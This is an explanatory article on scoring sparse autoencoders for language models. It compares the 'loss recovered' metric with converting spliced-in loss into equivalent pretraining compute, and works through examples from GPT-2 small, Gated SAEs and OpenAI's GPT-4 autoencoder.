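# Expressing a sparse autoencoder's spliced-in loss as equivalent pretraining compute

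## How a loss increase is converted into pretraining compute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, mostly train SAEs on language models, which predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. They hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a sentiment.

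An SAE's reconstruction of a model's internal state is almost never exact. One way to measure what is lost is to put the reconstruction back into the model, see how much worse it predicts text, and estimate how little pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text) would produce a model that predicts equally badly. The result is expressed as a percentage of the original model's pretraining compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024), from OpenAI, proposed this measure. Its largest SAE left GPT-4 with a loss that corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, while the more common score for the same SAE was 98.2%. The two numbers differ because they are calculated differently from the same increase in loss.

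### Splicing and the loss increase

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its values for one token at one layer are that token's activations at that layer.

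An SAE takes one such vector, x, and approximates it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the approximation as

x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Here x₀ is a fixed offset, the d's are unit-length directions, and the f's are nonnegative coefficients. The number of directions, M, is much larger than the number of entries in x. Each direction in this dictionary is called a latent, and it is active on a token when its coefficient there is above zero. Most latents are inactive on any given token. The average number active per token is the SAE's L0, the usual measure of its sparsity.

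An SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately while using few latents per token. In the standard recipe that Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe, training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues' TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients on each token. In both designs, using fewer latents per token gives a shorter description and, other things equal, a worse reconstruction.

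Squared distance is a poor guide to how much that worsening matters, because a language model may depend heavily on small parts of its activations and hardly at all on large ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports an extreme case in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction. The paper's SAEs accounted for 99.96% of the total variance there but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction, where nearly all of the token-specific content lies. So most groups also measure how the reconstruction affects the model.

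Researchers splice in the SAE by running the language model on a text as usual up to the chosen layer, replacing the activations there with the SAE's reconstruction, and running the remaining layers on that reconstruction. The later layers therefore don't receive whatever the SAE failed to capture.

Cross-entropy loss measures the effect of splicing. At each position in a test text, the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty is −ln p, in units called nats. The loss is the average penalty. A loss of 2.0 nats means that the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of about 13.5%; at 2.1 nats, it is about 12.2%. The loss increase is the spliced loss minus the intact model's loss on the same text, since even a perfect reconstruction would leave the model with its ordinary loss. Delisle and Tan call this increase the splice cost,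 and Gao and colleagues call it the delta cross-entropy.

Some groups also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's full set of predicted probabilities before and after splicing. The conversion into compute has to use the cross-entropy loss, however, because that is the quantity researchers have measured as a function of compute.

### Loss recovered

A loss increase of 0.1 nats means little by itself to most readers, and many papers therefore scale it. The scaling requires a third run of the model. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the protocol goes as follows: run the intact model on 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens each and record the loss, run it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and run it a third time with the activations at that place set to zero. The third run is a zero ablation, and it serves as the worst case. The score is

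loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_intact) / (L_zero − L_intact)

A perfect SAE scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs the zero vector scores 0%. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still lists this score among the field's standard metrics.

The problem is the denominator. The residual stream is the only channel from the model's lower layers to its upper ones, so zeroing it halfway up destroys everything the lower layers computed, including the identity of the words. The upper layers then receive the same input whatever the text was, and that input is unlike any they received in training. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a public evaluation page for one SAE on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, gives a loss of 2.94 nats for the intact model, 3.05 with the SAE spliced in at layer 12, and 12.44 under zero ablation. The ablated model therefore does about as badly as a uniform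 random guess over Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, which would have a loss of about 12.45.

The SAE's increase of 0.11 nats is very small next to the denominator of 9.5 nats, so loss recovered is 98.8%, which the page rounds to 0.99. An SAE that increased the loss ten times as much would still score 88%. Gao and colleagues object more generally that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can earn a high score.

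Loss recovered can also be computed against a baseline other than zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activations with their batch average, arguing that zeros push the network outside its normal range of states. The average keeps whatever is common to all tokens, so the ablated model has a lower loss than it would with zeros, the denominator shrinks, and the same SAE gets a lower score. To compare loss recovered between two papers, a reader needs the raw losses as well as the baseline each paper used.

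Where the autoencoder is spliced in affects the loss recovered score as much as the choice of baseline does. Zeroing the output of a single sublayer, such as an MLP, removes only that sublayer's contribution to the residual stream, so the loss rises far less than when the whole stream is zeroed. This makes the denominator of the score small, and a modest splicing error can then produce a score that looks bad. A loss recovered of 90% at one location may reflect less harm to the model than 99% at another.

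### Scaling laws

The alternative is to compare the loss increase with how much compute it takes to lower a language model's loss by training. Across many experiments, a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute increases. Researchers call the curves fitted to these results scaling laws.

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens that it sees in training. One can spend a given budget on a large model and little text or on a small model and a lot of text. For each budget there is a split that gives the lowest loss, and the compute-optimal curve joins those best results. Barkeshli and colleagues find that it fits the form

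L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the common interpretation that E corresponds to the entropy of natural text, since no reader can fully predict what people write next. The loss above E is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. A sets its scale, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks.

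The exponents for language are small. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated 0.16 to 0.18 when they refit the data behind Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how best to divide compute between model size and text. Halving the reducible loss takes about 76 times the compute with an exponent of 0.16, and 1,024 times with an exponent of 0.1. This is why a small loss increase can convert into a large drop in equivalent compute.

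A power law of this kind summarizes experiments over some range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that different regimes can have different slopes and advises treating the law as a local empirical model.

### From a loss increase to a fraction of compute

Suppose that the intact model lies on such a curve. It used compute C₁ and has the loss L_intact. Splicing raises the loss by d. The question is at what smaller compute, C₂, the curve passes through L_intact + d. Subtracting E from both losses leaves

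L_intact − E = A·C₁^(−a)

L_intact + d − E = A·C₂^(−a)

Dividing the second line by the first removes A:

1 + d / (L_intact − E) = (C₂/C₁)^(−a)

Raising both sides to the power −1/a gives the compute-equivalent fraction:

C₂/C₁ = (1 + d / (L_intact − E))^(−1/a)

Two features of this expression make the equivalent compute sensitive to the loss increase. First, the loss increase is divided by the reducible loss, which is much smaller than the gap between the model's loss and that of a random guess. Second, the exponent −1/a is large in magnitude. With a = 0.1, the bracket is raised to the tenth power and then inverted.

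In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 2.0 nats, the SAE adds 0.1, and the reference curve has E = 1.6 and a = 0.1. The reducible loss is 0.4, and the SAE increases it by a quarter, so the compute-equivalent fraction is 1.25^(−10), or about 11%. If zero ablation gives a loss of 13, the same SAE has a loss recovered of 1 − 0.1/11, or about 99%.

Repeatedly halving the model's compute gives a rough check on the 11%. The first halving raises the loss by about 0.029 nats, the second by about another 0.031, and the third by about another 0.033. Together they add about 0.093 nats and leave an eighth (12.5%) of the original compute, so an increase of 0.1 nats takes slightly more than three halvings.

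For a small loss increase d, the fraction is close to exp(−d/s), where s = a·(L_intact − E). Here s is the slope of the reference curve at the intact model, the number of nats the loss falls when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the example, s is 0.04, and the approximation gives 8% where the full formula gives 11%. The approximation is lower because the curve is steeper for smaller models.

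The conversion depends mostly on the slope of the loss curve near the intact model. A curve with the right slope there but no irreducible loss would give 9% in the example, compared with 11% for the original curve. Changing one constant alone has a much larger effect. Moving E from 1.6 to 1.8 cuts the answer from 11% to under 2%, and moving a from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it to 33%. But anyone who fits a curve to real data cannot change one constant alone, because a higher E requires a higher a for the curve to still pass through the measured points.

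Fits that omit the constant E tend to get the slope wrong somewhere on the curve. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six models from the Pythia family, a public series trained on the same data, omitting E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the mean squared error almost tenfold. The shape of the whole curve matters more when the spliced loss is further from the intact loss.

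Because of the slope, a loss increase also has to be quoted together with the model it belongs to. On the invented curve, a weaker model with a loss of 2.4 has a reducible loss of 0.8. For this model, an increase of 0.1 is equivalent to cutting pretraining compute to 31% of the original, compared with 11% for the stronger model.

### Three reference curves

The formula presupposes a curve, and in practice there are three places to get one.

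The first is a fitted scaling law of the form above. It requires a grid of training runs that vary in model size and amount of text. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to keep only the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fit the law to the remaining points. The grid can be large; the Chinchilla data that Barkeshli and colleagues reanalysed contain 245 combinations of model size and token count. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also repeats runs, averaging over five random seeds to estimate the best loss at each level of compute. Hardly anyone who trains an SAE has the compute for this, so the practical alternative is to use published constants. This assumes that the model under study lies on a curve fitted to other models, other text and often another tokenizer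 (the program that cuts text into tokens).

Using a family of smaller models avoids most of that. If the developer has trained several models of different sizes with the same architecture and data, one can run them all on the test text, plot loss against compute, and read off where the spliced loss falls. This requires no formula, but the result is an extrapolation unless one model in the family has a higher loss than the spliced model and another has a lower one. Gao and colleagues mention that OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, and Pythia is the obvious candidate among public models. However, the smaller models may not be compute-optimal. The six Pythia models in the fit by Barkeshli and colleagues were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters also used about a tenth of the compute. A different mix of model size and training text would have given a lower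 loss for that compute.

The third curve is the model's own training run. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses it to calculate "pretraining compute recovered", the percentage of its total pretraining compute that the model had used when it reached the reconstruction's validation loss. The curve comes from validation losses logged during training or measured afterwards on saved checkpoints. The architecture and tokenizer match automatically, and a team that trained the model itself needs no extra training runs. But an unfinished run differs from a finished run on a smaller budget, partly because its learning rate (the size of each update) has usually not yet come down.

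The three curves show slightly different things: the loss that the best use of less compute would have achieved, the loss that the developer's smaller models did achieve, and the loss that this particular model had earlier in training. I know of no reason to expect their compute estimates to agree to better than about a factor of two, so the name of the curve should appear next to the percentage.

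### The same text, tokenizer and context length

Whichever curve one uses, its losses have to come from the same test as the spliced loss, because loss per token depends on much besides the quality of the model. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Tokenizers that cut text into longer pieces make each token harder to predict. Models also predict worse when they have less preceding text, so short test sequences give higher losses.

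SAE evaluations use very different context lengths. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens throughout, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 128, and Neuronpedia lists 1,024 for its Gemma SAE. Scaling-law constants also vary with the conditions. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained an irreducible loss of about 1.82 for the Chinchilla runs and about 2.80 for their own two-layer models, which used a 100-token context and a different corpus. Depth, text and context length all changed between the two fits, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one of them, but a spliced loss from one setting cannot be placed on the curve from the other.

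Suppose the SAE test on the invented model uses shorter sequences, on which the intact loss is 2.2 and the spliced loss is 2.3. Reading 2.3 off the original curve gives a compute-equivalent fraction of 0.4%. This is wrong, because the same curve gives 1.7% for the intact loss of 2.2, as if the untouched model had lost more than 98% of its own compute. A sound reference curve must give 100% for the intact model, which is quick to check.

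A common fix is to take only the loss increase from the SAE test and add it to the intact model's loss on the reference curve. In the example, this gives 11% again. The method assumes that the loss increase carries over from one kind of text to the other, which may not hold because the missing information may matter more when the model has a long context to draw on. If the reference models are available, running them on the SAE's test text is safer.

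### What happens to comparisons between SAEs

The conversion does not change the ranking of SAEs at the same place in the same model. The intact loss, the zero-ablation loss and the constants of the reference curve are the same for all of them, so loss recovered and the compute-equivalent fraction both fall as the loss increase d rises. A researcher who only wants to pick the best SAE for one layer therefore does not need the conversion.

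The distances between them change a great deal. Here are four invented SAEs for the model in the example:

| Loss increase (nats) | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 99.1% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 97.3% | 0.4% |

Loss recovered falls linearly with the loss increase d, on a scale of 11 nats, so all four SAEs score within the top three percentage points. Equivalent compute falls roughly exponentially with d, on a scale of 0.04 nats, so the same four SAEs range from most of the model's compute to almost none. Halving the loss increase from 0.10 to 0.05 nats raises loss recovered by less than half a percentage point but nearly triples the equivalent compute. Rounding obscures the differences further, because a loss recovered of 0.99 in this model covers every loss increase from 0.055 to 0.165 nats, which is equivalent to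 anywhere from 28% to 3% of its compute.

Loss recovered and equivalent compute can rank SAEs differently when the SAEs are at different places in the same model. Suppose a second SAE replaces the output of a single sublayer and raises the loss by 0.05 nats, while zeroing that output would raise it by 0.5. Its loss recovered is 90%, well below the 99% of the residual-stream SAE, which raises the loss by 0.1 nats. Yet it leaves the model with 31% of its compute, compared with 11% for the residual-stream SAE. The rankings differ because loss recovered measures the loss increase relative to the increase from zeroing, while the compute figure depends only on the SAE's own loss increase. An SAE at an unimportant place can therefore get a good compute figure without capturing much.

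## GPT-2 small and Gated autoencoders: the doubts about "loss recovered"

Researchers judged explanations of neural networks by training compute before anyone applied the idea to SAEs. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that interpretability research would do little to make AI safer. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied in the comments by describing what success in mechanistic interpretability would have to look like.

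### Greenblatt's 90% standard

Greenblatt wrote that researchers would first need to break a model into parts, and should then be able to understand almost any randomly chosen part very well. By "very well" he meant that their understanding accounts for 90% of the bits of optimization applied to that part. A bit of optimization roughly halves the possible settings that training could have ended in. Nobody can count these bits in a large model, so he roughly translated the standard into training compute. The understanding should be enough to build an AI that works as well as the original would have with only 90% of its training compute.

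He added that this probably means explaining well above 99% of the loss. For example, in the invented model from the previous section, which has a loss of 2.0 nats, cutting compute by a tenth raises the loss by only about 0.004 nats. If zero ablation gives a loss of 13, an explanation needs a loss recovered of 99.96% to meet Greenblatt's standard. With a baseline only 1 nat worse than the intact model, it still needs 99.6%. The SAE in the earlier table that left the model with 11% of its compute scored 99.1%, so nearly the whole range that Greenblatt cared about lies within the last percentage point.

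Greenblatt thought existing work was far from this. His example was a study of curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved edges. The study explained about half of the loss, which he guessed was well under 10% of the bits. He wrote that published explanations typically perform worse than much smaller models, even though researchers choose the parts that are easiest to explain.

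His standard has two further conditions that a compute percentage cannot measure. The explanation has to be short, though for a model with a trillion parameters that could still mean 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The parts it leaves out also must not be predictably more or less important than the parts it covers. Because loss is an average over tokens, an explanation could reach the 90% mark while missing a rare behaviour such as deception, which is what a safety researcher most wants to find.

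Researchers disagree about whether interpretability needs to meet so high a standard. Greenblatt thought it did, because simpler top-down methods can also address questions such as whether a model is deceptive, and he saw no easier way for mechanistic work to beat them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind mostly agreed with Greenblatt's comment but had a wider category of research in mind. He described interpretability as a bet on new tools that could strengthen other safety techniques, for example by letting one AI in a debate criticise another's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. A partial explanation might be good enough for that.

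### Twelve autoencoders for GPT-2 small

Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (February 2024) released SAEs that many researchers could run themselves. GPT-2 small, the smallest model in a family that OpenAI published in 2019, has 12 layers. Bloom trained one SAE on the residual stream at the input to each layer. Each SAE has about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

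The post describes the reconstructions as high quality, because the model's loss is 3.3 nats when intact and between 3.3 and 3.6 with one SAE spliced in. Half of the layers are shown here, with the loss increase worked out from the rounded figure of 3.3:

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Spliced loss (nats) | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.15% | 3.32 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 26 | 96.97% | 3.48 | 0.18 |
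| 6 | 50 | 93.90% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.05% | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 54 | 91.12% | 3.52 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.30% | 3.57 | 0.27 |

The increases are rough because the intact loss is rounded to 3.3, so it could be up to 0.05 nats higher or lower. An error of 0.05 is a third of the increase at layer 6 and more than the increase at layer 0. It would hardly affect loss recovered, but it would greatly affect a conversion to compute.

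These SAEs look excellent by the usual score, loss recovered. The post's summary table doesn't give the zero-ablation loss, but if zeroing the residual stream makes GPT-2 small guess uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, that loss is 10.8 nats. The layer 6 SAE would then recover 98% of the loss, and the worst of the twelve SAEs would recover 96%.

The table also shows that variance explained is a poor guide to loss. The SAE at layer 3 captures 97% of the variance and the one at layer 9 only 92%, yet splicing in the layer 3 SAE raises the loss more. When Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own post, he admitted that SAEs had worked better than he expected, but argued that they can reconstruct only "a much smaller model" because they capture just 65% of the variance. His conclusion may well be right, but it needs a measurement of loss to support it.

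### The objection and the concession

A commenter on Bloom's post objected that 0.3 nats of loss seemed substantial. The commenter recalled this as roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on the Pile, the text collection used to train them. The commenter gave no compute figure, but training compute in this family is proportional to model size, so the smaller model used about 15% as much as the larger one.

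Someone in the thread guessed that something like this was probably true, but said nobody could yet do the comparison properly because the loss figures came from different texts and tokenizers, and OpenAI had released no GPT-2 smaller than GPT-2 small.

The commenter had compared a loss increase with the loss gap between two models, which removes some of the effect of text and tokenizer because easier text lowers both losses in each pair. The more serious problem was that there was no GPT-2 smaller than GPT-2 small, so there was no curve to read the spliced loss from. A published scaling law could have replaced the curve, with the drawbacks already described. The reply proposed attaching SAEs to GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large instead and comparing them with smaller GPT-2 models, and predicted similar damage there.

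Bloom accepted the point. He wrote that he had wanted a comparison of this kind and that the claim in the post should be amended to "pretty good as compared to our previous results". The post had already explained why reconstruction quality matters by comparing SAEs to DNA sequencing. A biologist would doubt a sequencer if a gene it had sequenced did not work when put back into a bacterium. In the comments, Bloom added that one or two wrong letters in a gene can kill the bacterium, so a reconstruction that is accurate on average may still be useless. It bothered him that SAEs did not recover performance better, though he thought the community could work on it.

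### Does the loss on all text matter?

Another commenter questioned whether the comparison with smaller models was relevant. The commenter argued that it makes sense only if the reconstructed model is meant to compete with the original on all kinds of text, which someone using SAEs to explain a narrow task or to monitor a model for lies doesn't need.

The commenter replied that an SAE which fails on the full range of text probably hasn't found the variables that the network computes with. On a narrow enough set of texts, almost any method can give a perfect reconstruction. For a single token, one can declare the activation vector itself to be the only latent, reconstruct it exactly, and "explain" each layer as multiplication by one number. This explanation would be nonsense and would fail on the next token. The commenter also argued that a network of limited size must handle its many tasks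 with a smaller number of general algorithms. If researchers need a different explanation for each task, and the explanations don't combine into one that gives a good loss everywhere, they have probably missed those algorithms. The commenter considered a low loss increase a minimum requirement, but not a guarantee that an SAE would predict behaviour on new inputs.

A commenter doubted this premise, replying that large models may owe their abilities to a huge number of crude rules of thumb, in which case there is no small set of algorithms to miss. The commenter also noted that some explanations of narrow tasks had held up on examples chosen to break them, but conceded that neither side could settle the matter.

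A small experiment in the thread suggests why success on a narrow test can mislead. A commenter kept only the strongest few latents in an SAE's reconstruction and checked where one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, attended. The head needed only the strongest three latents to attend to the name "Mary" rather than "John", but it needed more when "John" was changed to "Martha". The commenter guessed that weak latents matter when the text calls for a fine distinction. If so, a test without such distinctions will not detect their loss.

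The average loss can also hide unevenness. In an earlier experiment, a commenter spliced an SAE into one layer of GPT-2 small and found that most pieces of text had about the same loss as before, while a long tail had much higher loss. A smaller model trained from scratch might not fail in that pattern. So even a correct compute percentage measures only the average increase in loss, and the spliced model may behave quite unlike the smaller model with the same average loss.

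### Splicing in all twelve at once

Each loss in Bloom's table comes from a run with a single SAE in place. The commenter who raised the 0.3 nats asked what would happen with all twelve in place at once. The errors should add up, perhaps faster than linearly, unless every SAE misses roughly the same information and the later layers don't use it. Bloom had never tried more than one SAE at a time. He had once or twice looked at how activations diverge after an SAE, and found that errors in early layers propagated to later ones.

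If the errors simply added, the twelve increases in the table would total about 1.7 nats, giving a loss of about 5.0. The geometric mean probability of the right token would fall from 3.7% to 0.7%. Nobody in the thread measured the actual loss, which could be lower because a later SAE may discard information that an earlier one already lost.

The effect on equivalent compute is larger. Suppose the invented model has twelve SAEs, each of which alone would leave it with half of its compute. If their loss increases add, all twelve together leave it with about 0.2%. Tracing a computation through several layers requires an SAE at each one, so the percentage for a single layer overstates how much of the model the whole set explains.

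### Texts longer than 128 tokens

A different commenter tried to reproduce the results for two layers and got much higher losses. On OpenWebText, the spliced loss was 6.45 nats at layer 1, compared with Bloom's 3.33, and 4.38 at layer 7, compared with Bloom's 3.45. Bloom put an 80% probability on a simple bug. He had sampled text from the model with an SAE in place, and it read about as well as usual, which he took to rule out losses as high as the commenter's. They worked through several possible causes, including padding, the choice of text and an offset in the SAE's code.

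Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested his SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens, while the commenter had tested them on texts of any length. The reconstructions were as good as reported up to 128 tokens but much worse beyond that. When the commenter cut the test texts to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

The commenter's own SAE for a small Pythia model had no such problem, and the thread offered two possible reasons. First, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each token's position, so an SAE trained on short sequences gets no training on the vectors for position 129 and later. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode relative position inside the attention computation and generalise better to long texts. Second, the commenter had trained on sequences of varying length. A reply suggested that the damage came from the combination of learned position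 vectors and short training sequences, and that changing either would fix it. Bloom planned to train on longer contexts to find out.

An SAE's loss increase can therefore depend on the length of the test text far more than the intact model's loss does, and this affects any conversion to compute. A percentage measured at 128 tokens would not have revealed the failure. The commenter suggested reporting the loss increase both at the training length and for texts of any length, and a compute figure would also need to be reported both ways.

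### Gated SAEs

Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who mentored Bloom on the project, also co-wrote the Gated SAE paper that Google DeepMind's interpretability team released in April 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to fix a side effect of the penalty that makes SAEs sparse. The penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, so training pushes coefficients below their correct values even when the right latents are active. If the correct coefficient is 1 and the penalty has weight 1, training chooses the coefficient f that minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is one half.

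In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder decides which latents are active and another estimates how large their coefficients are. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLP layers (which process each token separately), and the residual stream. Training a Gated SAE can take up to 1.5 times the compute of an ordinary one, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

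They plotted loss recovered against L0. At every site they tested, Gated SAEs did better than ordinary ones, needing about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. In a small blind study, human raters found the latents of the two designs about equally interpretable.

### The "compute efficiency hit"

Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the team's AI Alignment Forum announcement of the paper, asking why they had chosen zero ablation as the baseline. In his experiments it destroyed the loss completely, so he doubted that recovering 90% meant much. He wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, despite having a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. He suggested, as a more natural measure, "the equivalent compute efficiency hit".

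The invented model supports his suspicion. At 90% loss recovered, its loss is 3.1 nats, which corresponds on its reference curve to about two millionths of its pretraining compute. The fitted curve is unreliable that far from the data, but the estimate is so small that his point would hold even if the error were large.

Nanda called zero ablation "pretty sketchy" and preferred to replace activations with their mean, especially in the residual stream. Conmy said the team had used zero ablation mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because a mean baseline requires specifying where the mean comes from. The revised paper would list the raw losses so readers could scale them as they wished.

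Nanda also thought the question was irrelevant to the paper's claim, since changing the measure would not alter which SAE was better. He is right about the main result, because "the same loss with half as many latents" stays true on any loss scale. The scale affects only the size of the improvement at a fixed L0.

Their objections to Gao's proposal concerned cost, precision and comparisons between sites. Conmy wrote that calculating the hit is really expensive because it requires knowing about smaller models as well as the SAE. Gao answered that smaller models are cheap compared with the large one and that many model series already include them. His answer is persuasive for a company that trains its own models, and for Pythia-2.8B, which the team had tested and whose series includes smaller public models. It would not have helped Bloom with GPT-2 small.

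Nanda worried that making scaling laws precise enough is a pain, and Gao did not address this in the thread. How much it matters depends on the SAE. If the slope of the reference curve is uncertain by 20% either way, the true figure for an SAE that leaves the invented model with 11% of its compute could be anywhere from 6% to 16%. For one that leaves 78%, the range is only 73% to 81%. A rough curve is therefore good enough to show that an SAE is very good, but it leaves the figures for poor ones uncertain by a factor of two or more.

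### Attention, MLP and residual stream

Conmy's remaining objection was that the measure doesn't transfer well between sites. He wrote that splicing in an SAE barely affects the loss at an attention layer's output, affects it more at an MLP's output, and affects it most in the residual stream.

Loss recovered is also hard to compare between sites. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, an interim report from early 2024, calls its SAEs good because they often recover more than 80% of the loss. In the residual stream of the same model, recovering 80% would mean a loss increase of about 1.5 nats if zero ablation reduces the model to uniform guessing. That is more than five times the increase from Bloom's worst SAE. At an attention output where zeroing raises the loss by, say, 0.3 nats, recovering 80% would mean an increase of 0.06 nats.

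Gao replied that the problem affects any measure based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model contain information of different importance. Conmy then edited his comment to withdraw the objection about transfer, writing that one could always rescale the compute figure into something like "compute efficiency recovered". He still saw the measure as a useful but resource-intensive addition to loss recovered, rather than a replacement.

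Conmy did not give a formula for this rescaling, and the obvious one uses zero ablation as the baseline again. Suppose that at a minor site in the invented model, zeroing the activations raises the loss by 0.05 nats and splicing in the SAE raises it by 0.02. Zeroing leaves the model with the equivalent of 31% of its pretraining compute and splicing leaves it with 61%, so the SAE recovers 30 of the 69 percentage points lost by zeroing, or 44%. At such a site the score depends heavily on the baseline, as loss recovered does. In the residual stream the baseline hardly matters, because replacing the activations with either zeros or their mean would leave the model with almost no equivalent compute. The rescaled figure there is about the same as the raw one.

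Gao's team adopted the raw figure for GPT-4 later that year, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the resulting 10% to show how much performance a model loses when an SAE is spliced into it.

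## GPT-4: 98.2% of loss recovered, 10% of pretraining compute

Gao's team at OpenAI published these two scores, both for the same SAE, in June 2024, two months after the Gated SAE paper.

### The autoencoder

Gao and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and a series of increasingly large models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, in texts of 64 tokens each. The activations came from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. The team chose a layer near the end because it should contain many features, but avoided the last layers, which specialise in predicting the next token.

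Large dictionaries tend to fill up with dead latents, which stop activating partway through training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. The team fixed most of this by initializing each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and adding a second loss term that trains the dead latents to model whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct. In the 16-million-latent SAE, only 7% of latents were dead.

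The team ran out of compute before this SAE had converged, so a fully trained dictionary of the same size could presumably do somewhat better. The SAE uses the TopK design, which fixes the number of latents active on each token at k, but neither the main text nor the appendices give k for the largest SAE. The team's other GPT-4 SAEs had k between 32 and 512. OpenAI's later SAE for GPT-4o, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), had k = 64 and 2.1 million latents, and was trained on 136 billion tokens.

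The missing k matters because more active latents make reconstruction easier. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of converged GPT-4 SAEs as a function of k and the number of latents, with error measured as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activations. For 16 million latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.30 at k = 32 and 0.19 at k = 512. A compute figure of 10% would be a much better result at k = 32 than at k = 512.

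### The argument for compute

Gao and colleagues report the 98.2% only in a footnote, "for completeness". They give the 10% in the body of the paper, with a few sentences on why they prefer it. They want to know how good a reconstruction is in absolute terms, and they consider equivalent compute a "more natural" measure because they object to the zero-ablation baseline.

The two scores are consistent, because any model with the same loss as the spliced GPT-4 would also score 98.2% on loss recovered, including one trained from scratch with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

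The team did not answer Conmy and Nanda's objections about cost and the precision of scaling laws, though OpenAI was unusually well placed to do so. One of the paper's plots covers subject models whose pretraining compute ranges from about a millionth of GPT-4's up to GPT-4's own. If these models served as the reference curve, the team could have read off the 10% without extrapolating, but they do not say whether they did.

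OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), lists the result among the work's limitations and equates the spliced model's performance with that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". "Performance" is a broader term than "loss". The paper measured how well the spliced model predicts text but did not test whether it answers questions or writes code as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Loss can be a poor guide to such abilities. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model 1% the size of GPT-3 that beats humans at next-token prediction.

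### How large was the loss increase?

Gao and colleagues did not publish the reference curve, the text on which they measured the loss, or GPT-4's loss with or without the SAE. Their ICLR 2025 version repeats both scores and adds none of the missing data. This may be because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret.

An outsider can only work backwards from the 10%. On a scaling law with exponent a, a tenfold cut in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^a. The increase in nats then depends on the size of the reducible loss, which is also unknown for GPT-4. The last two columns use 0.4 and 0.8 nats as examples:

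| Exponent a | Rise in reducible loss | Loss increase if reducible loss is 0.4 nats | Loss increase if it is 0.8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 26% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 41% | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The largest increase in the table is nearly seven times the smallest, and all six are equivalent to 10% of pretraining compute.

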